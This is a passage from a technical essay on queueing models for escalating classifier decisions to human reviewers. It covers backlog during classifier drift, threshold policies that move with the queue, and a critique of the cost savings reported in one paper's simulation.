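The gain here is only 0.014 reviews a minute, or less than one an hour, because the two cutoffs under separate limits were already close and the gain grows roughly with the square of the difference between them. The gain is larger when drift is severe and lasts a substantial share of the time, and when many cases have scores near the thresholds. If drift made errors ten times as costly and lasted half the time, separate limits would require 7.09 reviews a minute and a long-run limit 6.89, a gain about 15 times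 as large. The common cutoff also increases delay. In the original example, it makes the backlog grow by 1.29 cases a minute during drift instead of 0.83.

A policy that also takes the backlog into account cannot reduce the requirement any further. Neely proves this for a broad class of queueing systems with limits on long-run averages. Over a long period, a backlog-dependent policy automates each kind of case in each state with some frequency. A policy that ignores the backlog and automates at random with those same frequencies has the same average number of reviews and the same average error cost. A threshold that moves with the backlog can still shorten waits.

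### What the result depends on

The example is feasible only if the operator notices drift quickly. An operator who cannot tell drift from normal has to use the same threshold in both reliability states. To meet even the long-run tolerance of 0.5, that threshold would have to be 0.221, which sends 6.03 cases a minute to review, just over capacity. To meet the tolerance in each state separately, it would have to stay at the drift value of 0.189, which sends 6.83 cases a minute to review.

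The theorem also treats the time shares π_θ as fixed, so the policy cannot make drift more or less common. Wang and Rachev acknowledge that this is a simplification, because verdicts from human review can help retrain the classifier. If more review during drift shortened the average spell from five minutes to four, Λ_req would fall to 5.90 before counting the extra reviews. Sending reviewers more than the minimum could then save at least as many reviews as it adds, a possibility that the theorem excludes.

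Cases in the model stay in the queue until they are reviewed. When the expected wait exceeds the reversibility window, *SARC* recommends adding staff, changing the escalation rule or blocking the action by default. Letting cases expire would keep the queue short even beyond the boundary, but it would not meet the tolerance. If the classifier's provisional verdict becomes final when a case expires, the system has in effect automated that case, and the expected error cost counts against ε. Blocking by default also causes errors, because it turns away legitimate users.

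Automated cases take up no human time in Wang and Rachev's model, but Bartolucci and Vivo study workflows where AI-assisted tasks still need human time for review and rework. If handling every arriving task with AI assistance would take all the available human time or more, and so would handling every task manually, no division of tasks between the two can stabilise the queue. In the example, checking a random 2% of automated cases after the fact would take 0.08 reviews a minute, more than the spare capacity of 0.064.

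Finally, the model assumes that reviewers never make mistakes, so a reviewed case adds nothing to the error cost. If the organisation counted reviewers' errors against the same tolerance, and they added only 0.02 per arriving case, 0.48 would remain for automated errors and the example would be just past the boundary. More review may not be safer, either. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewers who tire and finds that escalating every case lets through more danger than escalating a moderate share, although this result follows from the assumed fatigue and not from data on real people.

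### When no single review is conclusive

Ten years before Wang and Rachev, Massoulié and Xu studied a similar question in *On the Capacity of Information Processing Systems* (2016), for experts who are never certain. In their model, jobs arrive in a steady stream, each with a hidden label, such as a patient's disease or the animal in a photograph. An expert's inspection takes time and gives only a noisy clue. The system can ask several experts about the same job before it settles on a label. Massoulié and Xu look for the smallest number of experts that keeps the system stable while the probability of a wrong answer is at most δ.

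Stability is trivial in Massoulié and Xu's model without an accuracy requirement, as it is in Wang and Rachev's, because the system could guess every label and need no experts. In both models, the accuracy requirement determines the workload. Massoulié and Xu's model has no classifier to settle easy cases, so a stricter requirement means more inspections of each job, whereas in Wang and Rachev's model it means that more cases get a single review.

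The number of inspections depends on how much evidence each one provides. Massoulié and Xu measure this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of how much more likely an expert's answer is under the true label than under a rival one. For a yes-or-no question and experts who are right 90% of the time, it is 0.9 ln 9 − 0.1 ln 9, or about 1.76. They prove that the evidence collected on a job must average at least

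(1 − δ) ln((1 − δ)/δ) − 1/e

For δ = 1% that is 4.18, so each job needs at least 2.4 inspections on average. For δ = 0.01% it is 8.84, and the minimum rises to 5.0. Making errors a hundred times rarer about doubles the minimum because it grows with ln(1/δ).

Experts differ in which labels they can recognise, so choosing the right expert for a job requires some idea of its label, which is what the system is trying to find out. Massoulié and Xu's policy starts with a few inspections by randomly chosen experts to get a rough guess of the label. It then assigns most of the work to experts who are good at confirming that guess, and sends jobs where the guess fails to a final stage for more inspections. They prove that the ratio of the number of experts this policy needs to the smallest possible number approaches 1 as δ approaches zero. The policy does not require knowing how common each label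 is.

The convergence is slow. The bound on the excess is an unspecified constant times √(ln ln(1/δ)/ln(1/δ)), and that square root is still 0.49 at δ = 0.01%. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing how the requirement scales than for setting staffing levels at ordinary error rates.

Massoulié and Xu also require the error probability to be at most δ for jobs of every true label. This kind of limit is stricter than one on average error cost, because an overall tolerance would let errors concentrate on rare labels.

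The two models differ most at zero tolerance. With perfect reviewers, the workload can never exceed the arrival rate. Nine reviewers can complete 10.8 cases a minute, which would be enough in the worked example for any tolerance, including zero. With Massoulié and Xu's noisy experts, the required number of experts grows without limit as δ approaches zero, so no finite team can eliminate errors.

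## Backlog and delay during periods of high error

At ε = 0.5, the five reviewers in the worked example fall behind during drift, and the capacity theorem guarantees only that they catch up in the long run. Until then, the excess reviews wait in the queue. This buffer lets the organisation keep to its tolerance during drift by doing some of the reviews later.

Reviewers' idle time cannot be stored, so the most a team can gain from a quiet period before drift begins is an empty queue. Wang and Rachev compare the queue to a capacitor, which stores charge in quiet times and releases it when needed. An overdraft is a closer analogy, because the backlog that builds up during drift takes up reviewers' time after the classifier recovers.

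### The backlog from one drift spell

A fluid approximation gives a quick estimate of the debt. It treats cases as a steady flow and ignores the random timing of arrivals and reviews. If drift begins with an empty queue and lasts D minutes, then

backlog at the end of drift = (λ_min(drift) − mμ) × D

time to clear the backlog = backlog / (mμ − λ_min(normal))

In the example, the backlog grows by 0.826 cases a minute during drift and shrinks by 0.287 a minute afterwards. A five-minute drift leaves about 4 cases, the newest of which waits about 40 seconds, and the team clears them in 14 minutes. The backlog from each minute of drift therefore takes 2.9 minutes of normal running to clear. The system is stable because it has four minutes of normal running for each minute of drift.

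Now suppose both states last 100 times as long, so that drift spells average 500 minutes and normal spells average 2,000. The system still spends 20% of its time in drift and Λ_req is still 5.94 cases a minute, so it passes the stability test by the same margin as before. But a typical drift spell now leaves a backlog of about 410 cases. The newest of them waits 69 minutes, and the team needs about a day to clear the backlog.

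The longer periods of high error are also more realistic, since a repaired model can take hours to weeks to arrive. A week of drift would leave a backlog of about 8,300 cases, which would take 20 days to clear.

### Queues with fluctuating load

The fluid calculation is too optimistic because it leaves out random clumping, which matters a great deal at 99% utilisation, and assumes that the team has cleared one backlog before the next drift begins. Both effects are present in a queueing model whose arrival rate switches at random between a high and a low level (one form of Markov-modulated arrivals). Gupta, Wolf and colleagues (2006), in *Fundamental characteristics of queues with fluctuating load*, warn that formulas for constant rates predict such queues poorly.

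A formula from Grosof, Hong and Harchol-Balter (2024), in *Analysis of Markovian Arrivals and Service with Applications to Intermittent Overload*, shows how poorly. Cases arrive at rate λ_H in high spells and λ_L in low ones, with a long-run average of λ. High spells end at rate α_H, so they last 1/α_H on average, and low spells end at rate α_L. A single reviewer has exponential review times and utilisation ρ < 1. The average number of cases waiting or under review is then at most

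ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + F), where F = (λ_H − λ_L)² α_L α_H / (λ (α_L + α_H)³)

and it falls short of this bound by at most (λ_H − λ_L) α_L / (α_L + α_H)². The factor ρ/(1 − ρ) is the average for a constant arrival rate, and F measures what the fluctuation adds. If both kinds of spell last 100 times as long, α_H and α_L both fall by a factor of 100 and F rises by the same factor, although utilisation does not change. Yechiali and Naor had solved this model exactly long before. The newer proof has the advantage of explicit bounds, including a tighter upper bound for slow switching.

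Applying the formula to the worked example means treating the five reviewers as one who works five times as fast. This simplification changes the result little because the system is so close to full load. F is 0.13 for five-minute drift spells and 13.3 for 500-minute ones. In every row of the table, normal spells last four times as long as drift spells and Λ_req is 5.94.

| Average drift spell | Fluid backlog after one drift | Wait for the newest case | Time to clear | Long-run average number of cases |
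|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 4 | 41 seconds | 14 minutes | 105 |
| 50 minutes | 41 | 7 minutes | 2.4 hours | 210 |
| 500 minutes | 413 | 69 minutes | 24 hours | 1,250 |
| 1 week | 8,300 | 23 hours | 20 days | 23,000 |

When drifts last five minutes, nearly all of the long-run average backlog comes from random clumping of arrivals, since a constant arrival rate would already give 93 cases. When drifts last 500 minutes, the average is 1,250 cases, and changes in the arrival rate account for more than nine tenths of it. This average is three times the backlog a single drift leaves, because drifts vary in length and, by the fluid approximation, 72% of them begin before the team has cleared the backlog from earlier ones. By Little's law, a backlog of 1,250 cases means an average of three and a half hours from arrival to verdict.

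A backlog can build up even when a system has plenty of spare capacity on average. Grosof and colleagues describe a server that runs at 20% load for five sixths of the time and at 200% for the remaining sixth. Its average load is 50%, which is within the limit that standard advice sets for computer systems. At a constant 50% load, the system would hold one job on average. If the overloads last as long as it takes to complete 20 average jobs, the formula gives an average of about 11 jobs.

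Gupta and colleagues also proved that as switching slows, the average response time moves in only one direction, which depends on the slack in each phase (the completion rate minus the arrival rate). Vesilo, Harchol-Balter and Scheller-Wolf (2021), in *Scaling Properties of Queues with Time-Varying Load Processes*, extended this work and found that switching speed has no effect when both phases have equal slack. The average number in the system is then ρ/(1 − ρ).

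In the example, equal slack would mean a review capacity of 5.78 cases a minute in the normal state and 6.89 in drift, which still averages 6.0. The long-run average would then be about 93 cases in every row of the table. So a large part of the delay comes from having too much reviewer time in the normal state and too little in drift. The difference of 1.1 cases a minute is a little less than one reviewer's output. An organisation can't move a reviewer in and out for a five-minute drift, but it could plausibly do so for a drift that lasts a day.

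### Holding a case until someone reviews it

While a bank holds a suspicious payment or an office leaves an application undecided, the automated system makes no error on that case. The customer or applicant still has to wait, and the error tolerance does not measure that delay.

In the worked example, delay costs 0.5 a minute for each case in the system. With five-minute drifts, the system holds an average of 105 cases, so delay costs about 52 a minute, roughly ten times the 5 a minute that the tolerance allows for automated errors. With 500-minute drifts, delay costs about 625 a minute. An organisation could report that its queue was stable and that it had met its error tolerance, even though delay made up nearly all of its costs.

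Some of this harm depends on rules that the organisation can change. *Flow-by-Flow* proposes that patent offices and similar bodies fix the legal date of a submission when it is filed, so that applicants keep that date even if review is slow. It argues that a right to submit does not imply a right to immediate processing, and that an overloaded institution with no explicit rule for rationing review will ration it anyway, through delay and less careful scrutiny. This is reasonable for patents, but it helps less with a held salary payment, where the delay itself causes the harm.

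An organisation that wants to protect applicants needs a limit on waiting as well as a limit on errors. If arrivals were steady, a maximum mean time of d minutes from arrival to verdict would require roughly

Λ_req ≤ mμ − 1/d

A ten-minute limit lowers the usable capacity from 6.0 to 5.9 cases a minute, which is too low for the example's 5.94. A one-hour limit lowers it only to 5.98, which is enough for the example if arrivals are steady or drifts are short.

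Even if the queue is empty when drift begins, a case that arrives D minutes later waits 0.826D/6.0 minutes, or about 0.14D. To keep every wait under an hour, drift must end within about seven and a quarter hours. If it can last longer, spare time in the normal state doesn't help people who arrive near the end of the drift, and review capacity has to approach the drift workload. With a strict enough limit on delay, the team has to be large enough for the worst state, and the long-run average is no longer a useful guide to staffing. In the example, the workload in the worst state is 6.83 cases a minute, which requires six reviewers.

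Lykouris and Weng use a deliberately extreme example to show how an average can hide delay. Posts arrive only in an early period, when no reviewers are working, and reviewers start after every post has reached the end of its life on the platform. The reviewers' total capacity over the whole period is enough for every post, but they cannot review any of them in time.

The proposed remedy is to divide time into windows of limited length and require that the reviewers on duty in each window can handle the work admitted in it. The worked example meets this requirement only if each window is long enough to contain a drift and the normal running needed to clear the resulting backlog, which takes about 3.9 times the length of the drift. That is 19 minutes for a five-minute drift and 32 hours for a 500-minute one. Every case can therefore get a verdict on the day it arrives if drifts last five minutes,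 but not if they last 500.

### Harm from cases that stay live

When the classifier's provisional verdict applies while a case waits for review, as on a social platform, a backlog increases the harm from errors. In Lykouris and Weng's model, a wrong verdict in either direction does a fixed amount of harm each period until a reviewer corrects it or the post's lifetime ends.

Let h be the average expected harm per minute from an escalated case under the provisional verdict, and W the mean time until a reviewer's verdict. If harm accumulates at a constant rate, each escalated case adds h × W, and the tolerance becomes

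E[1(S < T) · c(S, θ)] + P(S ≥ T) · h · W ≤ ε

Solving for W gives a maximum delay:

W ≤ (ε − E[1(S < T) · c(S, θ)]) / (h · P(S ≥ T))

At the highest permitted threshold, T̄(θ), automated cases use up the whole tolerance, so the numerator is zero and no delay is acceptable. The operator has to lower T to leave some of the tolerance for the harm done while cases wait. Lowering T sends more cases to the same reviewers, which lengthens the wait and increases that harm.

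This leaves very little room in the worked example. If the organisation reserves 0.009 of its tolerance of 0.5 for waiting cases, required capacity rises to 5.97 and spare capacity halves to 0.032 cases a minute. The mean time to a verdict is then about 31 minutes, even with steady arrivals, and the reserve covers a harm rate of at most 0.0005 a minute, or about 0.7 a day. The organisation can do little better, because a larger reserve would lengthen the wait by more than it helped and a smaller one would cover too little harm.

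If the classifier's verdict stood for the whole life of an average escalated case, the expected loss would be about 10. If that loss accumulates evenly, a rate of 0.7 a day means the harm has to be spread over at least two weeks. If posts do their harm within a day, no threshold keeps five reviewers within the tolerance, although the system is feasible under the theorem. This happens because the five reviewers are working so close to full load. With a sixth, the mean time to a verdict would be under two minutes, and the system would easily stay within the tolerance even if posts did their harm within a day.

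Multiplying an average harm rate by an average wait probably still understates the loss, because the most harmful cases tend to wait longest. Gupta and colleagues proved that queues tend to be longer at the end of a high-load phase than at the end of a low-load one. In this system the high-load phase is drift, when the expected harm from a given post also doubles.

The finite lifetime of a post limits the harm from delay, because a post that nobody views any more does no further harm. Waiting for review therefore never does more harm than automating the case. But once waits are longer than lifetimes, it does just as much harm, and the organisation pays for the reviews as well. The late verdicts may still help to retrain the classifier.

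### Full queues and deadlines

Real systems often limit how many cases the queue can hold or how long a case may stay in it. The organisation then has to decide what happens to cases that exceed the limit.

When the queue is full, a common choice is to let the classifier's verdict stand. Suppose the queue in the example holds at most 100 cases and drifts are long. The queue fills after about two hours of drift, and from then on 0.83 of the 6.83 mandatory cases arriving each minute overflow. This is only 12% of them, but the organisation escalated these cases because errors on them are serious. Automating one during drift adds an average loss of about 15. Automating the overflow therefore adds 1.24 per arriving case to the existing loss of 0.5, for a total of 1.74, which is three and a half times the tolerance.

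Some overflow remains even when drifts are short. At a constant arrival rate of 5.94 cases a minute, random clumping would still fill a 100-case queue often enough to turn away about 0.6% of escalated cases. Automating those cases adds about 0.03 per arriving case to the error cost, raising it from 0.50 to 0.53. An organisation that sets its threshold at T̄ and automates its overflow will therefore exceed its tolerance if the queue ever fills. To stay within tolerance, it would have to lower the threshold, which would send more cases to a queue that is already overflowing.

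Deadlines have the same effect. If cases expire after ten minutes and reviewers take them in order of arrival, the wait reaches ten minutes after about 73 minutes of drift, when 60 cases are waiting. After that, cases expire as fast as they would have overflowed. Those that reach a reviewer have waited almost ten minutes. If most of the harm happens in that time, reviewers prevent little of it even at full speed, though a dashboard could still show a short queue and busy staff.

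*SARC* recommends refusing the action when the wait for a person is too long. It also defines a valid escalation rule as one that states its reversibility window and bounds the wait relative to that window. It calls escalation without such a bound "deferred autonomy", which accurately describes a queue whose expired cases default to the machine.

Refusing by default is a good rule when a refusal does little harm, such as when an agent can retry a purchase the next morning. In fraud screening or moderation, wrongful refusals may count towards ε, and a system already at T̄ has no tolerance left for them. An organisation that relies on this rule needs to estimate how often its queue will overflow and set aside part of the tolerance.

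A third option is to hold excess cases outside the review system. The admissions cap in *Flow-by-Flow* does this by limiting the total time that reviewers spend on cases in each period, for example to 100 hours a week for a group of patent examiners. This protects the examiners from overload, but the delay can still grow without limit. People whose cases are held outside are still waiting for a verdict, so a measure of delay has to start when the case arrives, not when the review system admits it.

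If some cases have to go without review, automating the least risky ones reduces the loss from errors. When the queue is full, the next case to arrive is automated whether its risk score is 0.2 or 0.7. In the long drift, the operator could instead automate the same number of cases but choose the least risky of those above the threshold, by raising T from 0.189 to about 0.223. The loss from automated errors would then be 0.85 per arriving case, about half of the 1.74 that results from automating whichever cases arrive when the queue is full, but still well above the tolerance of 0.5.

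## Moving the escalation threshold with the backlog and the error rate

An operator can raise the threshold a little with each case that joins the queue, rather than waiting until the queue is full, and lower it when the classifier gets worse. Wang and Rachev derive the rule that does this at the lowest total cost, and report that it costs less than half as much as a fixed threshold. The rule is correct, but the reported saving is far too large for the system they describe, and the rule conflicts with the error tolerance.

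### The cost of one more case

The controller in Wang and Rachev's model automates or escalates each arriving case based on its risk score s, the number of cases q waiting or under review, and the reliability state θ. Automating the case costs c(s, θ) on average and leaves q unchanged. Escalating it costs the review fee, c_h, and adds one to q. Delay costs h(q) a minute, which is 0.5q in the worked example. The controller minimises the expected total of these costs over an unlimited future, discounting later costs at a rate α.

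Let V(q, θ) be the lowest expected future cost when q cases are in the system and the reliability state is θ. It satisfies a Bellman equation, which links the value of each state to the costs that arise there and the values of the states that can come next. After terms that cancel, Wang and Rachev's version is

αV(q, θ) = h(q) + λ E[min{c(S, θ), c_h + V(q+1, θ) − V(q, θ)}] − μ_q [V(q, θ) − V(q−1, θ)] + Σ r(θ, θ′) [V(q, θ′) − V(q, θ)]

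The terms on the right are the cost of delay, the cost of new arrivals, the reduction in cost from completed reviews and the effect of changes in reliability. Reviewers complete cases at rate μ_q, which is μ times the smaller of q and m. The rate of switching from state θ to state θ′ is r(θ, θ′).

The decision is in the minimum. The controller should escalate a case when

c(s, θ) ≥ c_h + V(q+1, θ) − V(q, θ)

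The left side is the expected error cost that a review would avoid. On the right, the difference between the two values of V is the shadow price of capacity, the expected future cost of adding one more case to the queue. The right side does not depend on s, and c(s, θ) increases with s, so the best policy is a threshold T*(q, θ) for each backlog and reliability state (Wang and Rachev, Theorem 1).

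In the worked example, T* is √((2 + shadow price)/50) in the normal state and √((2 + shadow price)/100) in drift. If the shadow price were zero, these would be 0.20 and 0.14, the fee-only thresholds that overload the five reviewers.

The threshold applies to expected cost, and is equivalent to a threshold on the score only if higher scores always mean higher expected costs. Saketos and colleagues found exceptions when they measured a language model's confidence by how often its repeated answers to a question agreed. Accuracy sometimes fell as agreement rose, so the best policy could send one question to the expert while accepting the model's answer to another with lower agreement.

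Solving the equation for both states takes a computer, but an operator who cannot see drift has a simpler problem. Errors then cost 60s² on average, because 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 100 = 60. If the operator minimises the long-run average cost a minute instead of a discounted total, that average replaces αV, and the shadow prices follow one backlog at a time:

| Cases waiting or under review | Shadow price | Threshold | Cases a minute sent to review |
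|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.215 | 6.2 |
| 5 | 1.69 | 0.248 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 3.17 | 0.293 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 5.2 | 0.346 | 3.3 |
| 30 | 6.8 | 0.382 | 2.6 |

Even with an empty queue, a review costs 0.77 more than its fee. The case's own time under review accounts for 0.42 of that, and the rest comes from the chance that it delays later cases.

With 30 cases waiting and five under review, the shadow price is about 7.5. It was about 25 for the same backlog when 5.4 cases a minute kept arriving regardless of the queue. It is lower now because the operator escalates fewer cases until the backlog clears, which takes about 15 minutes instead of 50, so an extra case delays fewer others.

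### Why the threshold rises with the backlog

Intuitively, a case that joins a long queue delays more of the cases behind it than one that joins a short queue, so the escalation threshold rises as the queue grows. Wang and Rachev call this rise "congestion shedding" (Theorem 2). It follows from the escalation rule if the shadow price never falls as q grows, or equivalently, if V is convex in q.

Wang and Rachev try to prove convexity by value iteration, which starts with V equal to zero everywhere and repeatedly applies the Bellman equation, so that the results converge to the true V. The limit is convex if each application preserves convexity. Delay costs and changes of reliability state do preserve it. For the admission step, where the controller chooses between automating and escalating, they argue that the best choice is the lower of two convex functions, but this is often not convex.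 For example, two U-shaped curves side by side are each convex, but the curve that follows the lower one at each point has a peak where they cross.

The conclusion is still true, because the two functions here are closely related: one is the other shifted by one case, apart from a constant. Blok (2011), in *Markov decision processes with unbounded transition rates*, gives a proof for a slightly more general admission step. For a case with expected error cost c, write the cost after the best choice as

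A(q) = min{c + V(q), c_h + V(q+1)}

Convexity requires A(q) + A(q+2) ≥ 2A(q+1). A(q+1) is a minimum, so it cannot exceed the cost of either action at q+1. It is therefore enough to show that A(q) + A(q+2) is at least the cost of some pair of actions taken at q+1. There are four cases, depending on the best actions at q and at q+2:

- The controller automates at both. The sum is 2c + V(q) + V(q+2). Since V is convex, this is at least 2c + 2V(q+1), the cost of automating twice at q+1.
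- The controller escalates at both. The sum is 2c_h + V(q+1) + V(q+3), which is at least 2c_h + 2V(q+2), the cost of escalating twice at q+1.
- The controller escalates at q and automates at q+2. The sum is c_h + V(q+1) + c + V(q+2), which is exactly the cost of automating once and escalating once at q+1.
- The controller automates at q and escalates at q+2. The sum is c + V(q) + c_h + V(q+3). Convexity makes V(q) + V(q+3) at least V(q+1) + V(q+2), so the sum is again at least the cost of one action of each kind.

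The inequality holds for every risk score, so it also holds for the average over scores.

The service step also requires V to increase with q, which it always does in this model. Each extra case puts another reviewer to work until there are m cases in the system, so the total completion rate rises and then levels off at m. The convexity argument needs V to be increasing at that point. Koole (2010), in *Monotonicity in Markov Reward and Decision Chains*, lists threshold policies among the standard results for queues whose service rate levels off in this way, and the same framework allows for a changing environment such as drift.

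Saketos and colleagues prove the same monotonicity for their own model, where the queue has a maximum length. They also restate the rule as a backlog limit for each confidence level. In the worked example, the operator who cannot see drift would send a case scoring 0.30 to review only if at most ten others were in the system, and a case scoring 0.264, the median, only if at most six were.

### What drift does to the threshold

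Drift has two opposite effects on the escalation threshold. It makes errors more harmful, which is a reason to lower the threshold and review more cases. It also makes review capacity scarcer, because more of the cases arriving in the next few minutes will need a person. This scarcity raises the shadow price of review capacity, which raises the threshold.

Wang and Rachev prove in Theorem 3 that drift lowers the threshold, an effect they call "safety buffering", but only under an assumption. The smallest increase in error cost at any risk score must be at least as large as the biggest increase in the shadow price at any backlog:

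min over s of [c(s, drift) − c(s, normal)] ≥ max over q of [shadow price in drift − shadow price in normal]

They describe this assumption as typical of high-stakes settings, where an error is far worse than a delay, but their own simulation does not satisfy it. Drift adds 50s² to the cost of an error. This term is zero at s = 0, so the assumption holds only if drift does not raise the shadow price at any backlog.

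Drift raises the shadow price, as an identity from Saketos and colleagues' convexity proof shows. In the admission step, the extra cost of having one more case in the system is the middle of three numbers: the shadow price at q, the shadow price at q+1, and c − c_h. Drift increases c, which either raises the middle number or leaves it unchanged, so value iteration never gives a lower shadow price in drift than in the normal state. The two prices also can't be equal at every backlog, because the middle number would then be higher on average in drift, and so would the price.

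Kumar, Lewis and Topaloglu (2013), in *Dynamic Service Rate Control for a Single Server Queue*, prove a similar result for a server that can change speed while the arrival rate fluctuates. An extra job costs at least as much in busier states as in quieter ones, provided that a busy state now makes busy states more likely later. Any system with two states meets this condition, but a system with three may not. In one of their examples, the arrival rate cycles from low to medium to high and back to low. With four jobs in the system, the server should work faster in the medium state than in the high one, because the low state comes right after the high one.

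Theorem 3 therefore does not cover the system that Wang and Rachev simulate, although a weaker assumption would be enough. Their proof compares the increase in error cost with the increase in the shadow price only at the threshold, so the increase in error cost at s = 0 is irrelevant. In the example, drift doubles the cost of every error, and the expected error cost at the normal threshold is 2 plus the normal shadow price. Drift lowers the threshold as long as it raises the shadow price by less than that amount. If the normal shadow price is 3.2, as it might be with ten cases in the system, drift would raise the threshold only if it pushed the shadow price above 8.4. That is unlikely when drift lasts five minutes, and the thresholds Wang and Rachev compute are lower in drift.

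Other kinds of drift could raise the threshold. Suppose drift made errors more harmful only on cases that score above 0.4. With a threshold of 0.25, automating a case at the threshold would carry no more expected harm than before. But reviewer time would be more valuable, because a long queue might force the operator to automate some of the riskier cases. The best response would be to review slightly fewer borderline cases and keep the capacity for the riskier ones. An alarm that lowers the threshold whenever the classifier's overall error rate rises would instead send more borderline cases to review.

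### A rising threshold and a fixed tolerance

Wang and Rachev derive the best policy without the error tolerance, which they introduce afterwards. The policy weighs errors against delay, so a large enough reduction in delay can always outweigh the errors. The tolerance sets a maximum threshold T̄(θ) for each reliability state. The shadow price grows without limit as the queue gets longer, so T*(q, θ) eventually exceeds T̄(θ).

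In the worked example, the policy exceeds the tolerance almost immediately. With ε = 0.5, the expected error cost at the highest permitted threshold is 2.75 in the normal state and 3.57 in drift. Subtracting the review fee of 2 shows that the policy exceeds the tolerance whenever the shadow price is above 0.75 in the normal state or 1.57 in drift. An operator who cannot see drift faces a shadow price of 0.77 when the system is empty. That operator's threshold starts at 0.215, already above the drift limit of 0.189, and reaches the normal limit of 0.234 when four cases are under review and one reviewer is still free. Over time, automated errors cost 0.69 per arriving case in the normal state and 1.38 in drift.

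The obvious fix is to use the lower of T*(q, θ) and T̄(θ). No case above T̄(θ) is then automated, but the threshold can't rise past T̄(θ) when the queue is long. The operator can still lower it, but that sends the reviewers more than the mandatory workload, and they have only 1% of their capacity to spare. The capped policy is therefore close to keeping the threshold at T̄(θ) all the time, which leaves an average of 105 cases in the system. It costs about 69 a minute (5 for errors, 12 for review fees and 52 for delay), compared with 21.7 for an operator who ignores the tolerance.

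That difference is the cost of meeting the tolerance with five reviewers, and it arises mostly because they are working so close to full load. With six reviewers, the capped policy would cost about 21 a minute, plus whatever the sixth reviewer's salary adds beyond the fee per review.

The operator can choose a policy between these two if the organisation treats its tolerance as an average over time within each state, rather than as a limit on the threshold at every moment. A low threshold in quiet minutes can then compensate for a high one in busy minutes. Suppose that, in the normal state, the operator uses a threshold of 0.218 for the half of arrivals that come when the queue is short and 0.249 for the half that come when it is long. Automated errors cost 0.4 per case in the first half and 0.6 in the second, so the average is still 0.5. The reviewers receive 6.10 cases a minute when the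 queue is short and 5.37 when it is long. The average is about 5.74, only 0.02 above the mandatory minimum of 5.71.

For that small amount of extra work, a long queue shrinks by 0.63 cases a minute instead of 0.29. But people whose cases arrive at busy times face a 50% higher expected loss from errors than those whose cases arrive at quiet times. Wang and Rachev's definition of a safe policy rules this out, because it applies the limit T̄(θ) at every backlog.

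### The simulated saving

Wang and Rachev simulated the moderation system for 10,000 minutes under three policies. One used a single fixed threshold, which they say they chose by a search for the lowest total cost. The second adjusted the threshold to the backlog but assumed average reliability at all times. The third used T*(q, θ), which adapts to both the backlog and drift. They reported these results:

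| | Fixed threshold | Adapts to backlog | Adapts to backlog and drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average total cost | 58.37 | 27.00 | 26.05 |
| Average queue length | 0.22 | 5.78 | 6.14 |
| Severe error rate | 40.85% | 4.65% | 2.54% |

The fully adaptive policy had a 55.4% lower cost than the fixed threshold. Adapting to the backlog accounts for 31.37 of the 32.32 reduction, or 97%. Compared with adapting to the backlog alone, also adapting to drift lowered the cost by 3.5% and the severe error rate by nearly half. Wang and Rachev do not define a severe error, so the importance of that last reduction is hard to judge.

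The fixed threshold's average queue length of 0.22 is suspicious. It counts cases under review as well as those waiting, so the five reviewers were idle about 96% of the time. Wang and Rachev attribute the policy's high cost partly to massive queues during bursts of arrivals, which does not fit such a short average queue. A queue this short implies a threshold of about 0.64, with only 2.6% of cases going to review. Such a policy is easy to beat because it lets costly errors through while reviewers are idle.

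A better fixed threshold is the median score, T = 0.264, which sends half of all cases to review. Drift does not affect the queue when the threshold is fixed, and under the stated parameters the average error cost is 60s².

- **Errors.** The formula for the expected error cost per arriving case gives 0.866 at τ = 0.264 and k = 60. At ten arrivals a minute, that is 8.66 a minute.
- **Review fees.** Five cases a minute at a fee of 2 cost 10 a minute.
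- **Delay.** Five reviewers who can finish 6 cases a minute receive 5, so utilisation is 83%. By the Erlang C formula, all five are busy 62% of the time. The average number waiting is 0.62 × 5, or 3.10, and another 4.17 are under review. These 7.27 cases cost 3.63 a minute.

The total cost is 22.3 a minute, 62% below the cost reported for the fixed threshold. It is also below the 26.05 reported for the fully adaptive policy, which should be impossible because the best adaptive policy can do anything a fixed threshold can. Setting the threshold at about 0.27 instead of the median lowers the cost slightly further, to 22.2.

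The reported figures seem to be costs per minute, although Wang and Rachev call them "normalized" without saying how. A fixed threshold of 0.64 costs about 57 a minute by the same calculation, close to the reported 58.37. A difference in units therefore probably does not explain the discrepancy. The misprinted review capacity does not explain it either, because the median threshold would cost even less, about 20.7, if the team could finish 7.5 cases a minute.

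The two adaptive policies are harder to check. The best policy that adapts to the backlog but not to drift costs 21.7 a minute and keeps an average of 6.2 cases in the system. Wang and Rachev's reported queue lengths of 5.78 and 6.14 are close to that average, but their reported costs are 4 to 5 a minute higher. Without their code, the source of the extra cost is unclear.

With the stated parameters, adapting to the backlog reduces the cost from 22.2 to 21.7, a little over 2%, whereas the reported reduction is 54%.

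No policy could come near the reported saving, whatever the units. Each review costs at least 2.42, which is the fee of 2 plus 0.42 for the time the case spends under review, even if it never has to wait. If the operator could buy unlimited reviews at that price and always knew the reliability state, the total cost would be 19.2 a minute, 14% less than with the best fixed threshold. No policy for five reviewers can save more than that.

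The simulation therefore supports the narrower conclusion that an adaptive threshold has a much lower cost than a fixed one that is badly wrong. The comparison between the two adaptive policies is more informative because both make full use of the reviewers. A further 3.5% cost reduction from adapting to drift is plausible, and the bound does not rule it out, but it is the difference between two figures that are both too high, and Wang and Rachev report no margin of error.

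The small saving also assumes that the operator knows the arrival rate and chose the fixed threshold to suit it. A threshold of 0.27 sends about 48% of cases to review, so if arrivals rose from 10 to more than 12.4 a minute, the backlog would grow for as long as the surge lasted. A threshold that rises with the backlog would stop that growth without anyone having to notice the surge, but it would also cause more automated errors. Lykouris and Weng's main objection to fixed thresholds in content moderation is that they don't adapt when the number of posts and the number of reviewers on duty vary during the day.

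### Simpler rules

Computing T*(q, θ) requires the arrival rate, the distribution of scores, the loss from errors in each state and the rates at which drift begins and ends. Few organisations know all of these.

Lykouris and Weng's rule needs much less information. It sends a post to review if the harm that an unreviewed post of that type would do over its lifetime, multiplied by a fixed weight, exceeds the number of posts of that type already waiting. The queue length approximates the shadow price, so the operator does not have to forecast arrivals or staffing. This approximation is reasonable in the worked example because each extra case adds about 0.3 to the shadow price between five and ten cases in the system, and about 0.2 between ten and twenty.

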